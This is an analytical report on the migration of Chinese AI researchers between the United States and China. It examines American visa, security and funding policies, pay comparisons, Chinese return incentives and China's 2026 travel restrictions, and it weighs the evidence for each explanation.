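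*The Securitization of Science (2026)* offers a less political explanation for the falling share of China's papers with foreign co-authors. Between 2018 and 2022, that share fell in all 20 subjects examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Security worries could hardly explain why it fell more in psychology than in engineering. The more likely reason for the decline is that China was producing many more papers of its own, which lowers the share even if the number of joint papers stays the same.

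Knight's figures for the two years fit this second explanation, because the number of joint papers rose slightly. They don't rule out a political effect, though, because without the tension the number of joint papers might have grown as fast as the conference.

Less collaboration could hurt both countries. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that joint papers had more influence than other work (*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*). Some of this may be because successful researchers attract partners abroad more easily, so they might have written influential papers anyway.

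Counting co-authored papers also leaves out much of the exchange between the two countries. Knight found that 106 of the Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2025 used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, far more than Chinese labs would have written with Meta. DeepSeek also built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama. Its engineers may never have left China, but they could start from a model that a heavily Chinese workforce had helped build in California.

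## Are American visa and security policies driving researchers away?

American policy has probably stopped more Chinese researchers from coming to the United States than it has driven out. One study of both effects found that, from 2016 to 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to come for a doctorate, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The broadest policies date from 2025 and 2026, which is too recent for good data on where researchers live.

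Few of these measures are aimed at AI, and several apply to every nationality.

| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative, 2018 | Professors with links to China | Ended in 2022 |
| Proclamation on military-linked universities, 2020 | New graduate students and visiting researchers from China | In force |
| Visa revocations and social media checks, 2025 | Students and visa applicants | Checks continue; extent of revocations unclear |
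| $100,000 H-1B fee, September 2025 | Workers hired from abroad | Blocked in court, under appeal |
| Four-year limit on student stays, July 2026 | Doctoral students | Final, with a start date in September 2026 |
| Fee for work after graduation, October 2026 | New graduates | Proposed |

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and illicit technology transfer. It dropped the programme in February 2022, when an official conceded that the initiative had created a "harmful perception" of bias against people of Chinese descent.

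The department never published a full list of cases. Simon cites a count by MIT Technology Review, which found at least 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88% of whom were of Chinese ancestry. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. By 2021 about a third had led to convictions. Many of the cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed money or posts in China to universities and funding agencies. Prosecutors dropped several of these, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

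Simon adds that most of the successful prosecutions involved employment contracts and tax. Simon also says that none involved industrial espionage, but in 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. Xu was not an academic, so his conviction doesn't strengthen the case for investigating professors.

The risk to an AI researcher depended on the employer. A computer science professor with federal grants and a summer post at Tsinghua had to worry about a criminal charge over a form left incomplete years earlier, while an engineer at Google filled in no such forms. Since many AI researchers were moving from universities to companies in these years, the programme may have affected them less than it did biologists or physicists.

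Chinese engineers and researchers at companies also told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues. Many who stayed in the United States described working under suspicion.

### Who can get a student visa?

In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, a policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden kept the proclamation in place.

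The American government has never published a list of the organisations. In practice the proclamation has mostly affected graduates of universities with close ties to the armed forces, such as Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology, both of which have large computer science departments. A graduate of either who wants to work on image recognition in California may therefore be refused a visa because of where they took their first degree, whatever they plan to study.

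Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, about a fifth of those who would otherwise start American graduate programmes in science and engineering. That is many times the number of AI researchers who return to China each year, though only a fraction of the students would have worked on AI. Recorded refusals understate the effect, because students who expect a refusal don't apply.

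The 2025 measures were broader and less predictable. That spring the government terminated the legal status of large numbers of foreign students, and some hid or left the country for fear of detention, according to ABC News' *Trump administration caps how long international students can stay in the US* (2026). The government restored many of the students' records after students sued. In late May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party and those in "critical fields". He didn't define the fields, but AI would be an obvious candidate.

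Nobody has published a count of the Chinese students who lost visas under Rubio's policy. In August 2025 Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then in the country. A student choosing a doctoral programme that year could not know whether the government would follow Rubio's policy or Trump's statement.

The government also paused new student visa interviews for several weeks in 2025 and then required applicants to open their social media accounts to inspection. For most Chinese applicants, this means delay and worry rather than refusal, but students can still lose their places if the term starts before their visas arrive.

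### The H-1B fee

In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa. The usual fee had been between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

The order exempted renewals and people already in the United States on student visas. Google would therefore not have had to pay the fee to hire a Chinese graduate who finished a doctorate at Stanford. It would have had to pay to hire someone straight from Tsinghua, or to rehire a researcher who had gone home to Shanghai for two years. So the fee gave almost no one a direct reason to leave, but it made it harder for people who left to return.

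Large AI companies could afford the $100,000 fee. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million. But for a university department or a small start-up, the fee could exceed the new hire's annual salary.

Some people exempt from the order still took it as a warning. *The Straits Times* interviewed Deepak, an Indian technology worker, for an article reposted as *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026). He said companies had been unsure whether the fee covered renewals and transfers. A laid-off H-1B worker has 60 days to find another job. Deepak found one, but he took his family back to India in May 2026, after 15 years in America. He isn't Chinese or an AI researcher, but his case shows how a policy can influence someone it doesn't legally apply to.

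In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas (NPR, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court rejected the government's request to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump nonetheless extended the order imposing the fee until 21 September 2027, so it could take effect again if the government wins its appeal. He has also proposed the separate $103,265 fee.

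Another rule change, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finalised in December 2025, may help AI researchers by giving applicants for better-paid jobs a higher chance in the H-1B lottery. AI companies pay well above the usual rate, so their recruits should do better than under a purely random draw.

### Time to finish a degree and permission to work

Until 2026 the United States admitted foreign students for as long as their degree took. In July, DHS issued a rule that limits their stay to four years unless the government approves an extension. ABC News reported that the rule would take effect in September and would also restrict changes of academic programme.

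Most doctorates take longer than four years, so almost every Chinese doctoral student in AI would need an extension partway through. Each extension involves biometric checks and background screening, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Administration Ends ‘Duration Of Status’ Rule For Foreign Students*. The rule will mostly add paperwork if officials approve nearly all extensions quickly, but it could force out students well into their research if officials reject those from certain universities or take many months to decide.

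The DHS secretary, Markwayne Mullin, described the primary purpose of foreign students as "completing their studies and returning home". By that description, a Chinese student who earns a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and goes straight back to Beijing has used the visa as intended. Supporters of high-skilled immigration count each graduate who goes back as a loss.

The proposed fee for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets students work after graduating, would most directly affect whether new graduates leave. In October 2026, DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one (*Optional Practical Training Fees*, 2026). A university would pay $100,000 for a computer scientist who used all three years.

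The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours high-skilled immigration, reports in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) that 67% of doctoral graduates on student visas use OPT. Simon adds that Chinese citizens made up nearly a quarter of people on the two-year science and engineering extension in 2023.

DHS gives fraud as its main reason. Its investigators found more than 10,000 participants working for "highly suspect employers". Some of these employers had listed homes as workplaces for hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress replies that these participants are about 3% of the total, and that the government could bar the suspect employers instead. DHS also wants universities to recommend fewer students, and only the most promising ones.

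That second aim could in principle favour AI researchers. Universities might pay the fee for a star machine-learning graduate, or let an employer reimburse them, and a frontier lab could easily afford it. Graduates who wanted to join a small company or stay in academic research would have more trouble. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of institutions have told the government they could not afford the fee and that passing it on to students would be unfair.

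The public comment period closed on 9 November 2026, and the fee has no start date, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). Students graduating in 2027 therefore have to plan without knowing whether the fee will apply to them.

### Cuts to research funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research in American universities. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,000 grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress refused, and in January 2026 it gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

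A professor who loses a grant may have to let a postdoctoral researcher go or admit fewer doctoral students. Uncertainty about the next budget can lead to the same decision, even if the money eventually arrives. Purdue's withdrawn offers show how quickly places can disappear, though universities can withdraw offers for several reasons.

Funding cuts affect Americans and foreigners alike, but foreigners on temporary visas have less time to look for another job. The cuts hardly affect researchers at OpenAI or Google, and could even help those companies hire people who would otherwise have stayed in universities.

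### Restrictions by American AI companies

American labs have added restrictions of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the government. The policy applies to customers, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from employing Chinese citizens. But a researcher who moves from an American lab to ByteDance can't use Anthropic's models through the new employer, even in California.

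Anthropic's public position on China contributed to at least one resignation. The other Yao Shunyu, the physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that month. In a blog post, he attributed about 40% of his decision to disagreement with the company's statements on China, including its description of the country as an "adversarial nation", and the rest to reasons he couldn't discuss.

In 2024, as Washington considered tighter limits on Chinese access to American computing power, Microsoft offered hundreds of its cloud and AI staff in China the chance to transfer to the United States and other countries. Such transfers would take workers out of China, the opposite of a reverse brain drain.

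Limits on the tools that American companies' staff in China can use may still lead some researchers to join Chinese companies. The Princeton student whom Nikkei Asia met at NeurIPS in 2025 had heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as colleagues in America. The student said that, if this was true, it would make more sense to join a Chinese company straight away. The rumour may be false, but American companies that want to hire people who have decided to live in China still have to persuade them that they'll be treated as well as colleagues elsewhere.

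There are no published figures on how often American AI labs turn down Chinese applicants for security reasons or keep Chinese staff away from sensitive projects. The high share of Chinese researchers on Meta's superintelligence team suggests that at least one leading company was willing to give them central roles in 2025.

### Did the China Initiative make scientists leave?

The best-known evidence is *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS by Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues. They used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had started publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose by about 75% after 2018, and roughly two-thirds of those leaving went to China.

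If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. Departures had therefore grown by 6–7% a year before the China Initiative and by about 20% a year after it began. If the earlier growth had continued, around 1,800 would have left in 2021. From these figures, we can attribute at most the other 800 or so departures to events after 2018.

Those events included the pandemic. In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China closed its borders a month later. Sheehan and Zhuang note that daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their earlier level in late 2025. A scientist with elderly parents in China could have moved home in 2021 because of the travel restrictions rather than anything the Justice Department did. The study also covers all of science, not just AI, and it counts people by ancestry, so some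 of them will have been born in America.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

If 61% of a profession considers leaving but only a few per cent leave each year, the survey is a better measure of morale than of migration. People with strong feelings about the subject were probably also more likely to respond. The fear could still harm American research, since 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them.

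A different 42% figure, often cited in the same discussions, comes from a 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. It is the share of scientists of Chinese descent who felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Fewer than one in ten other scientists felt the same. The comparison makes this survey more useful for judging the policy, because general anxiety about academic life would have shown up in both groups. Among scientists who weren't American citizens, 42% of the Chinese respondents also said the investigations had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7% of the others.

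Studies that compare scientists more and less exposed to these policies are better still. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, does this for medical research. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists for undisclosed foreign ties. The study compared American scientists who had previously written papers with partners in China to those whose partners were in other countries. After the investigations began, the work of scientists with partners in China fell behind, especially when measured by citations.

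This is stronger evidence of causation, because the pandemic and general changes in science should have affected both groups. But it measures the output of people who were still publishing in America, not how many left. It also covers medicine, where laboratories depend on federal grants far more than AI companies do.

The only direct evidence on established AI researchers is the follow-up of 100, ten of whom had moved to Chinese institutions after six years. Those years included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the first months of Trump's second term, but there is no earlier group to compare these researchers with. If about 1% of Chinese-origin AI researchers left each year before 2018, the 1.7% a year found since would be a large proportional increase, but only a few extra people in the sample.

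### The larger effect on arrivals

In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues studied both whether students came to the United States and whether they stayed. They used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to worsen. The 16% and 4% figures at the start of this section come from this study.

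Suppose 100 Chinese students would have come to the United States for doctorates and 85 would have stayed. With a 16% drop in arrivals, 84 come. If those 84 are also 4% less likely to stay, about 69 remain. The United States ends up with about 16 fewer researchers, about 13 of them because fewer students came.

The study covers science and engineering as a whole and ends in 2019, before the proclamation and the measures of 2025. In that period, students who avoided or left the United States became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, such as Britain, Canada or Australia, which complicates the idea that American restrictions send researchers to China.

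More recent figures also point to fewer arrivals, although they are less precise. Simon's table of Chinese students by subject implies a total of about 266,000 in 2024–25, nearly 30% below the 2019 peak. About 63,000 of them were in mathematics and computer science. The decline preceded Trump's second-term measures, and the pandemic accounts for part of it. In autumn 2025 the number of new foreign students of all nationalities fell by 17%, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education.

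Policy could also explain some of the steep fall in the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in America, but Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's data can't separate the effect of visa rules from that of China's growing AI industry.

Only forecasts are available for the proposed OPT fee. The Institute for Progress surveyed current and recent foreign students and concluded that they would be 40% to 80% less likely to try to stay if the fee took effect. It also used another study's estimates of supply and demand to predict that OPT participation would fall by 23% to 99%. That range is too wide to support much more than the conclusion that participation would fall. The survey covered students of all nationalities. They had reason to oppose the fee, so their answers may exaggerate how much it would deter them if they had a good job offer.

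No one seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers in the United States since January 2025 about whether they plan to leave and why. LinkedIn's survey of Chinese doctoral students abroad is the closest, but it covers every field and every host country.

The effects may also differ by rank. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between the countries because they have the money and contacts. Students and mid-career engineers may find it harder. This fits the American visa rules, which are easier on famous scientists than on new graduates. If Li is right, lists of prominent returnees are poor evidence of the effects of visa policy.

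### The security case for restrictions

Supporters of restrictions point out that the United States trains people, such as Yang Zhilin and some of DeepSeek's researchers, who later work for its main rival. They argue that it makes little sense to use export controls to limit the chips China can buy while teaching people how to use those chips.

Espionage is a separate concern. Proclamation 10043 accuses the Chinese authorities of using some graduate students and researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A researcher who doesn't want to help could still come under pressure through relatives in China. An American court has also convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets.

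The third argument is about military research. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a House committee identified about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had co-authors in China. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry. These findings are good evidence that the department vetted its grants poorly, but weaker evidence for limiting visas, since many of the Chinese co-authors were in China and the results were public.

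Some critics of broad restrictions also see security risks. Simon, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, calls intellectual property theft and illicit technology transfer real concerns. He wants tighter controls on military AI, advanced chipmaking and other sensitive work, but would leave basic research open. He would screen individual projects and treat nationality as one factor among several.

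The proclamation falls between Simon's approach and a ban on Chinese students. It excludes people based on their university, rather than on their nationality alone or their project. That makes it easy to administer, but it also keeps out a Harbin graduate who wants to study translation software while admitting a Tsinghua graduate who plans to work on drones.

### Do restrictions help China?

Simon argues that restrictions reduce the supply of talent to American labs and give China a stronger reason to build up its own. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of researchers are involved in economic espionage, but that it is hard to imagine theft as large as Chinese researchers' contributions to American AI. He favors making it easier for Chinese citizens with doctorates to work in the United States.

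Sheehan's comparison works for ordinary research but less well for a frontier lab, where one person might copy the parameters of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. The contributions of many honest colleagues would not make up for that theft. But a company can guard against it by limiting who has access to the parameters, and it needs to do so whatever its employees' nationalities.

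Part of Simon's argument is also hard to test. China was expanding its universities and research budgets long before 2018, so we don't know how much American restrictions have added to the effort. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover Institution's view that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China now trains frontier researchers itself. This weakens both positions, since refusing to train Chinese students does less to hold China back than it once did, and admitting them does less to keep China dependent on American universities.

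By a rough calculation, excluding Chinese students from American doctorates leaves China worse off only if an American doctorate makes a researcher about six times as useful to China as a Chinese one would. At the stay rate for recent graduates, of every 100 Chinese students admitted, about 83 will still be in the United States some five years after finishing, and at most 17 will be in China. If America refused all 100 and they studied and worked in China instead, China would have 100 researchers rather than 17. If half of the refused students settled in other countries, the threshold would be about three times.

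The result depends heavily on who the students are. Some hold Chinese government scholarships that oblige them to go home for two years after graduating. If 80 of every 100 in such a group went back for good, an American doctorate would need to make them only 1.25 times as useful for exclusion to hurt China. A narrow restriction on people who are very likely to return is therefore much easier to defend than a general one. The calculation leaves out both the work that the 83 do for American universities and companies and anything that researchers in America might pass to China.

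### What each side would need to show

Supporters of the restrictions would need to find out what happened to the people refused visas. The State Department knows whom it has refused under the proclamation, and many of them now have public careers. If most ended up in weaker research jobs than similar students who got visas, the policy has slowed China down. If they are at DeepSeek and Tencent, it has mainly deprived American labs of their work. Supporters would also need to show that screening by university catches more people with military or intelligence links than screening by project would.

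Showing that policy is driving researchers away requires separating its effect from other reasons for returning to China. One test could be to compare Chinese-origin researchers who hold American citizenship or green cards with those on temporary visas. Better jobs in China should attract both groups. If visa rules are the problem, departures should have risen mainly among researchers on temporary visas.

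The effect on arrivals would be easier to test with existing data. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample records each researcher's first university, so someone could check whether the share working in America after 2020 fell more among graduates of Beihang and Harbin than among graduates of equally good universities without close military ties. Any extra fall would measure the proclamation's effect. If the share fell by a similar amount in both groups, that would suggest most of those students had other reasons to stay in China.

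## What draws researchers to China, and what puts them off?

The biggest change in China's favour is that researchers can now do leading AI work there. Pay is usually a reason to stay in America. Since 2026, people who become important to China's AI industry may need official permission to travel abroad, which gives researchers a new reason for caution.

Most of the reasons returnees give are old. BloombergQuint's *Chinese Workers Abandon Silicon Valley for Riches Back Home* (2018) listed faster-growing salaries, opportunity and "a sense of home" as China's attractions ten months before the China Initiative began. If more researchers are returning now than in 2018, something must have changed.

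### Do Chinese companies pay more?

Chinese companies usually pay AI researchers less than American ones do. Times Higher Education reports that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as those at China's big technology companies. The Wall Street Journal also found that American companies generally still pay much more, although the Financial Times has reported that Chinese offers can exceed American ones after tax and living costs. Both newspapers may be right, because an offer to a sought-after researcher can be far above typical pay.

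The example below compares hypothetical salaries of $500,000 in California and $250,000 in Beijing. The Beijing salary is half the California one, which is the smaller of the two pay gaps that Times Higher Education gives. The example uses the 2025 tax rules for a single person and an exchange rate of 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

| | California | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $500,000 | $250,000 |
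| Taxes and social contributions | about $210,000 | about $83,000 |
| Left after tax | about $290,000 | about $167,000 |

The researcher in California has about $123,000 a year more to spend. To be equally well off in Beijing, she would need her living costs to be over $10,000 a month lower there. Most single people pay less than that in rent, so cheaper housing alone can't close the gap for them. A family that would pay for a house and two nursery places in California might come closer to breaking even in Beijing.

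Chinese offers can still be worth more if the salaries are closer. If living in Beijing saved $30,000 a year, an offer of about $420,000 there would match $500,000 in California. Shenzhen, where Tencent has its headquarters, refunds income tax above 15% to foreigners and some returnees who qualify, and for them about $305,000 would be enough.

Reports of very high pay offers should also be read with care. Xataka On's *Silicon Valley has a problem* describes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies were offering chip and AI engineers, including Western ones, up to three times their current pay. Three times a European salary may still be less than a Californian one. Such offers also aren't new, since by 2018 one Chinese start-up had reportedly given an AI engineer cash and shares worth up to $30 million over four years.

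Salaries matter less to founders such as Yang Zhilin, whose wealth depends on their shares. Most founders do far worse than he has, but a researcher who expects to succeed could reasonably accept a lower income for a few years.

### Leading work at home

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that by 2025 China offered many chances to work at the forefront of AI. Chinese employers also recruit abroad. Ant Group, the online marketplace Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS in 2025, where they hoped to meet potential returnees.

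The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose sharply after 2019, as Chinese companies and universities expanded their AI research. That expansion fits the timing better than most explanations, but the pandemic and tighter American visa rules came in the same years, so the timing alone can't show which mattered most.

Some researchers wanted this kind of work before it was fashionable. Pan Zizheng, for example, chose DeepSeek over Nvidia. In Sun (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company attracts such people because it works on "the most challenging problems". Sun adds that publishing models openly has made employees proud of their work and given some of them an online following. A researcher at an American lab that keeps its methods secret may have less public work to show.

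Another attraction is a senior job at a young age, such as Yao Shunyu's at Tencent. Rest of World's *Why Thousands Of Chinese Tech Execs Are Returning From US* (2025) reports that Chinese companies have given returning executives great freedom to start over, while universities have promised scientists their own labs. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Times Higher Education that many Chinese employees in America face a "bamboo ceiling", barriers that keep Asians out of senior posts.

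The complaint is about promotion, so the large number of Chinese researchers at American labs doesn't disprove it. Wu Yonghui's rise to vice president at Google doesn't disprove it either, because he is only one case. A proper test would compare how quickly Chinese-origin researchers and equally productive colleagues of other origins reach management, then check whether those passed over are more likely to leave.

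Researchers also talk about how quickly Chinese companies turn research into products. This is a weak reason to leave OpenAI or Google, because American companies can also reach huge audiences, as Tencent can when it adds an AI feature to WeChat. It is probably a stronger reason in robotics or electric cars, because engineers in China can work close to the factories that will make their designs.

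### Family, language and safety

Family is an obvious reason to go home, though its influence is hard to test. Kwan argues in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* that family ties and interest in working in China often resurface after long periods abroad. The Z.ai researcher who went back for his wife is one example. China's one-child policy may add to the pressure to return, since many researchers in their thirties and forties have no siblings to help care for ageing parents.

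But researchers also had families in China in 2005, when hardly any of them returned, so family can help explain a rise in returns only if something about it has changed. Aging parents may be one change, because the large group who left in the 2000s now have parents in their seventies. Visiting may also have become harder, because a researcher who fears that a visa problem will keep her from re-entering America can't easily visit a sick father.

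Figures for Chinese students in general show how strong the pull of home can be. According to Chinese government data cited by Kwan, 703,500 students left to study abroad in 2019 and 580,300 came back, or 82 returns for every 100 departures, up from about 15 in 2001. This isn't a true return rate, because most of those who came back in a given year had left in earlier years. Still, going home seems to be normal for Chinese students abroad, while most of those with American doctorates stay in the United States. Many of them presumably miss home just as much but have better jobs there.

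Language can matter as much for the rest of the family as for the researcher. A husband who struggles to find work in English may be able to resume his career in Shanghai, but a ten-year-old raised in California may find a Chinese state school very difficult. Kwan notes that international schools and Chinese campuses of foreign universities have given parents more choice. International schools are expensive, though, and the fees could use up whatever a family saves on rent.

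Lili Yang, who studies returning researchers at the University of Hong Kong, told Rest of World that political tension had made life in North America and parts of Europe feel less comfortable and safe. Researchers who feel less safe may be worried about street crime, hostility to Asians, or a government investigation. Xie and colleagues asked professors of Chinese descent only about their safety as researchers, so their survey can't show that the professors found Chinese cities safer to live in.

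### Grants, housing and residence permits

For about twenty years, the state has tried to make returning more attractive. Kwan lists programmes run by Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen alongside the national Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. Local governments compete, so a scientist may be able to combine national research money with a relocation payment from a city and housing from a university.

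The national programme for younger scientists offered recruits a one-off payment of 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, and between one and three million yuan for research. In the pay comparison above, the personal payment would make up for about seven months of lost income, so it is unlikely to persuade many engineers to leave Google. The research money matters more to a new professor, who might otherwise spend years applying for grants before hiring a team.

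Most of these programmes are old, so they alone can't explain a recent rise in returns. They may have become more attractive as American research funding became less certain. Kwan reports that China spent 3.61 trillion yuan, or 2.7% of its GDP, on research and development in 2024, so a returning professor also has a good chance of further grants after the first runs out.

For families, local household registration, or *hukou*, can be worth more than a cash payment, because it affects a child's access to state schools and where the child can sit the university entrance exam. Beijing and Shanghai restrict registration tightly but give many graduates of foreign universities an easier route to it. A returnee might therefore get local registration when a better-paid colleague from another province can't.

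In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young professionals and overseas researchers in science and engineering. It allows repeated entry and long stays and, unlike an H-1B, doesn't require an employer's sponsorship.

Most returnees don't need a K visa because they are still Chinese citizens. It could help those who have become American citizens, since China doesn't recognise dual nationality and treats them as foreigners. Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one, according to Song and Guan (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Former citizens may also face limits on owning companies in some industries, including telecommunications, which could matter to a returnee who wants to found a start-up.

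The Straits Times reports that China is struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers despite the new K visa and generous grants. The 2025 NeurIPS data includes few foreigners, but this is weak evidence of the visa's effect because most of those authors submitted their papers before the visa existed. It will take a few more years to see whether the visa makes a difference.

### Fewer chips, long hours and censorship

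American export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so a researcher at a Chinese lab may have to wait longer to run experiments or make them smaller. Nobody seems to have asked researchers how much computing power they would give up for a more senior job.

Long hours are a common complaint about Chinese technology companies. The best-known schedule is "996", or nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. China's Supreme People's Court declared the practice illegal in 2021, but some companies may still use it. Staff at some American AI companies also work very long hours, so a researcher with offers in both countries would learn more from comparing the two teams than the two countries.

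Working hours also change the pay comparison. If the $500,000 job in California takes 50 hours a week and the $250,000 job in Beijing takes 72, the California job pays nearly three times as much per hour before tax. If both take 72 hours, it pays twice as much.

Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other for researchers, as ByteDance's losses to Tencent show. A researcher with a good record can therefore expect plenty of other offers, but colleagues may leave halfway through a project. Office politics can also be a problem, since a newcomer hired above existing staff, as Wu was at ByteDance, can't count on their support.

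Lee told Times Higher Education that China still has many "unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints on academia" and that some returnees lose collaborators abroad. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University, also sees many problems in the Chinese science system, but calls the government's long-term funding a major attraction.

Censorship affects both work and daily life. China blocks Google and many other foreign websites, and companies must keep their chatbots from producing politically forbidden answers. In 2018, BloombergQuint described China's internet controls as the harshest in the country's history and a reason for engineers to hesitate. Researchers kept returning anyway, but censorship may still keep many others in America. We can't learn how many by interviewing only those who returned.

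### Who needs permission to leave China?

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before travelling abroad. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but extending them to private firms is unusual.

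The list includes founders, researchers and executives. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. A junior engineer with rare knowledge could therefore be on it. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports.

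The travel limits have grown in steps. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned them from going. Some engineers had to report foreign trips but didn't always need approval. By September 2026 the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). It isn't clear whether this applies to every family, and officials don't refuse all travel.

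These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected. China's industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. The basic claim is still credible because it fits China's older practice and the case of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. After Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, Beijing demanded that the deal be undone and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China.

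A formal regulation from the State Council (2026), China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September 2026. It is separate from the approval system and lets officials stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken certain rules, such as those on exporting or importing technology, and the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Officials normally have to explain the decision in writing, but they can withhold the explanation if giving it might affect national security.

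Song and Guan conclude that a person's job or employer alone isn't enough for a ban under this regulation, but they note that it sets no fixed limit on how long a ban can last. They advise AI research staff to check whether their knowledge falls under export controls before they travel, and companies to review cases in which employees plan to join a foreign competitor. Someone who moves from Alibaba to OpenAI could therefore face legal questions in China that someone moving from OpenAI to Alibaba would not.

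ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which sees the regulation as a sign of how serious China is about keeping technical knowledge at home. China's immigration agency, however, told the state-run Global Times that the regulation would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026).

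The agency may be right about the regulation, but under the approval system that Bloomberg describes, an AI engineer who has broken no rule may still need permission to attend a conference in Vancouver.

This makes a return to China harder to undo for a researcher in California. She might have planned to spend three years at DeepSeek and then come back, as many Chinese researchers once did. But the more successful she is in China, the greater the risk that officials will refuse her permission to travel. She could then lose a green card by staying away too long, or be separated from a husband who kept his job in America.

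The limits could also encourage some people to leave China earlier. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose at the start of their careers whether to stay or go abroad. But the limits will keep some established researchers in China who would otherwise leave, so China's retention rate could rise even if working there became less attractive. The rules are too new for the migration data to show these effects.

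### Why the reasons people give are weak evidence

People often explain a decision after they have made it. Someone who lost the H-1B lottery may say she wanted to be near her parents. That may be true, but she might have stayed in America if she had won. Someone who left for a large pay rise may prefer to talk about serving the country. Both may be sincere, since most people have several reasons and can't easily tell which one was decisive.

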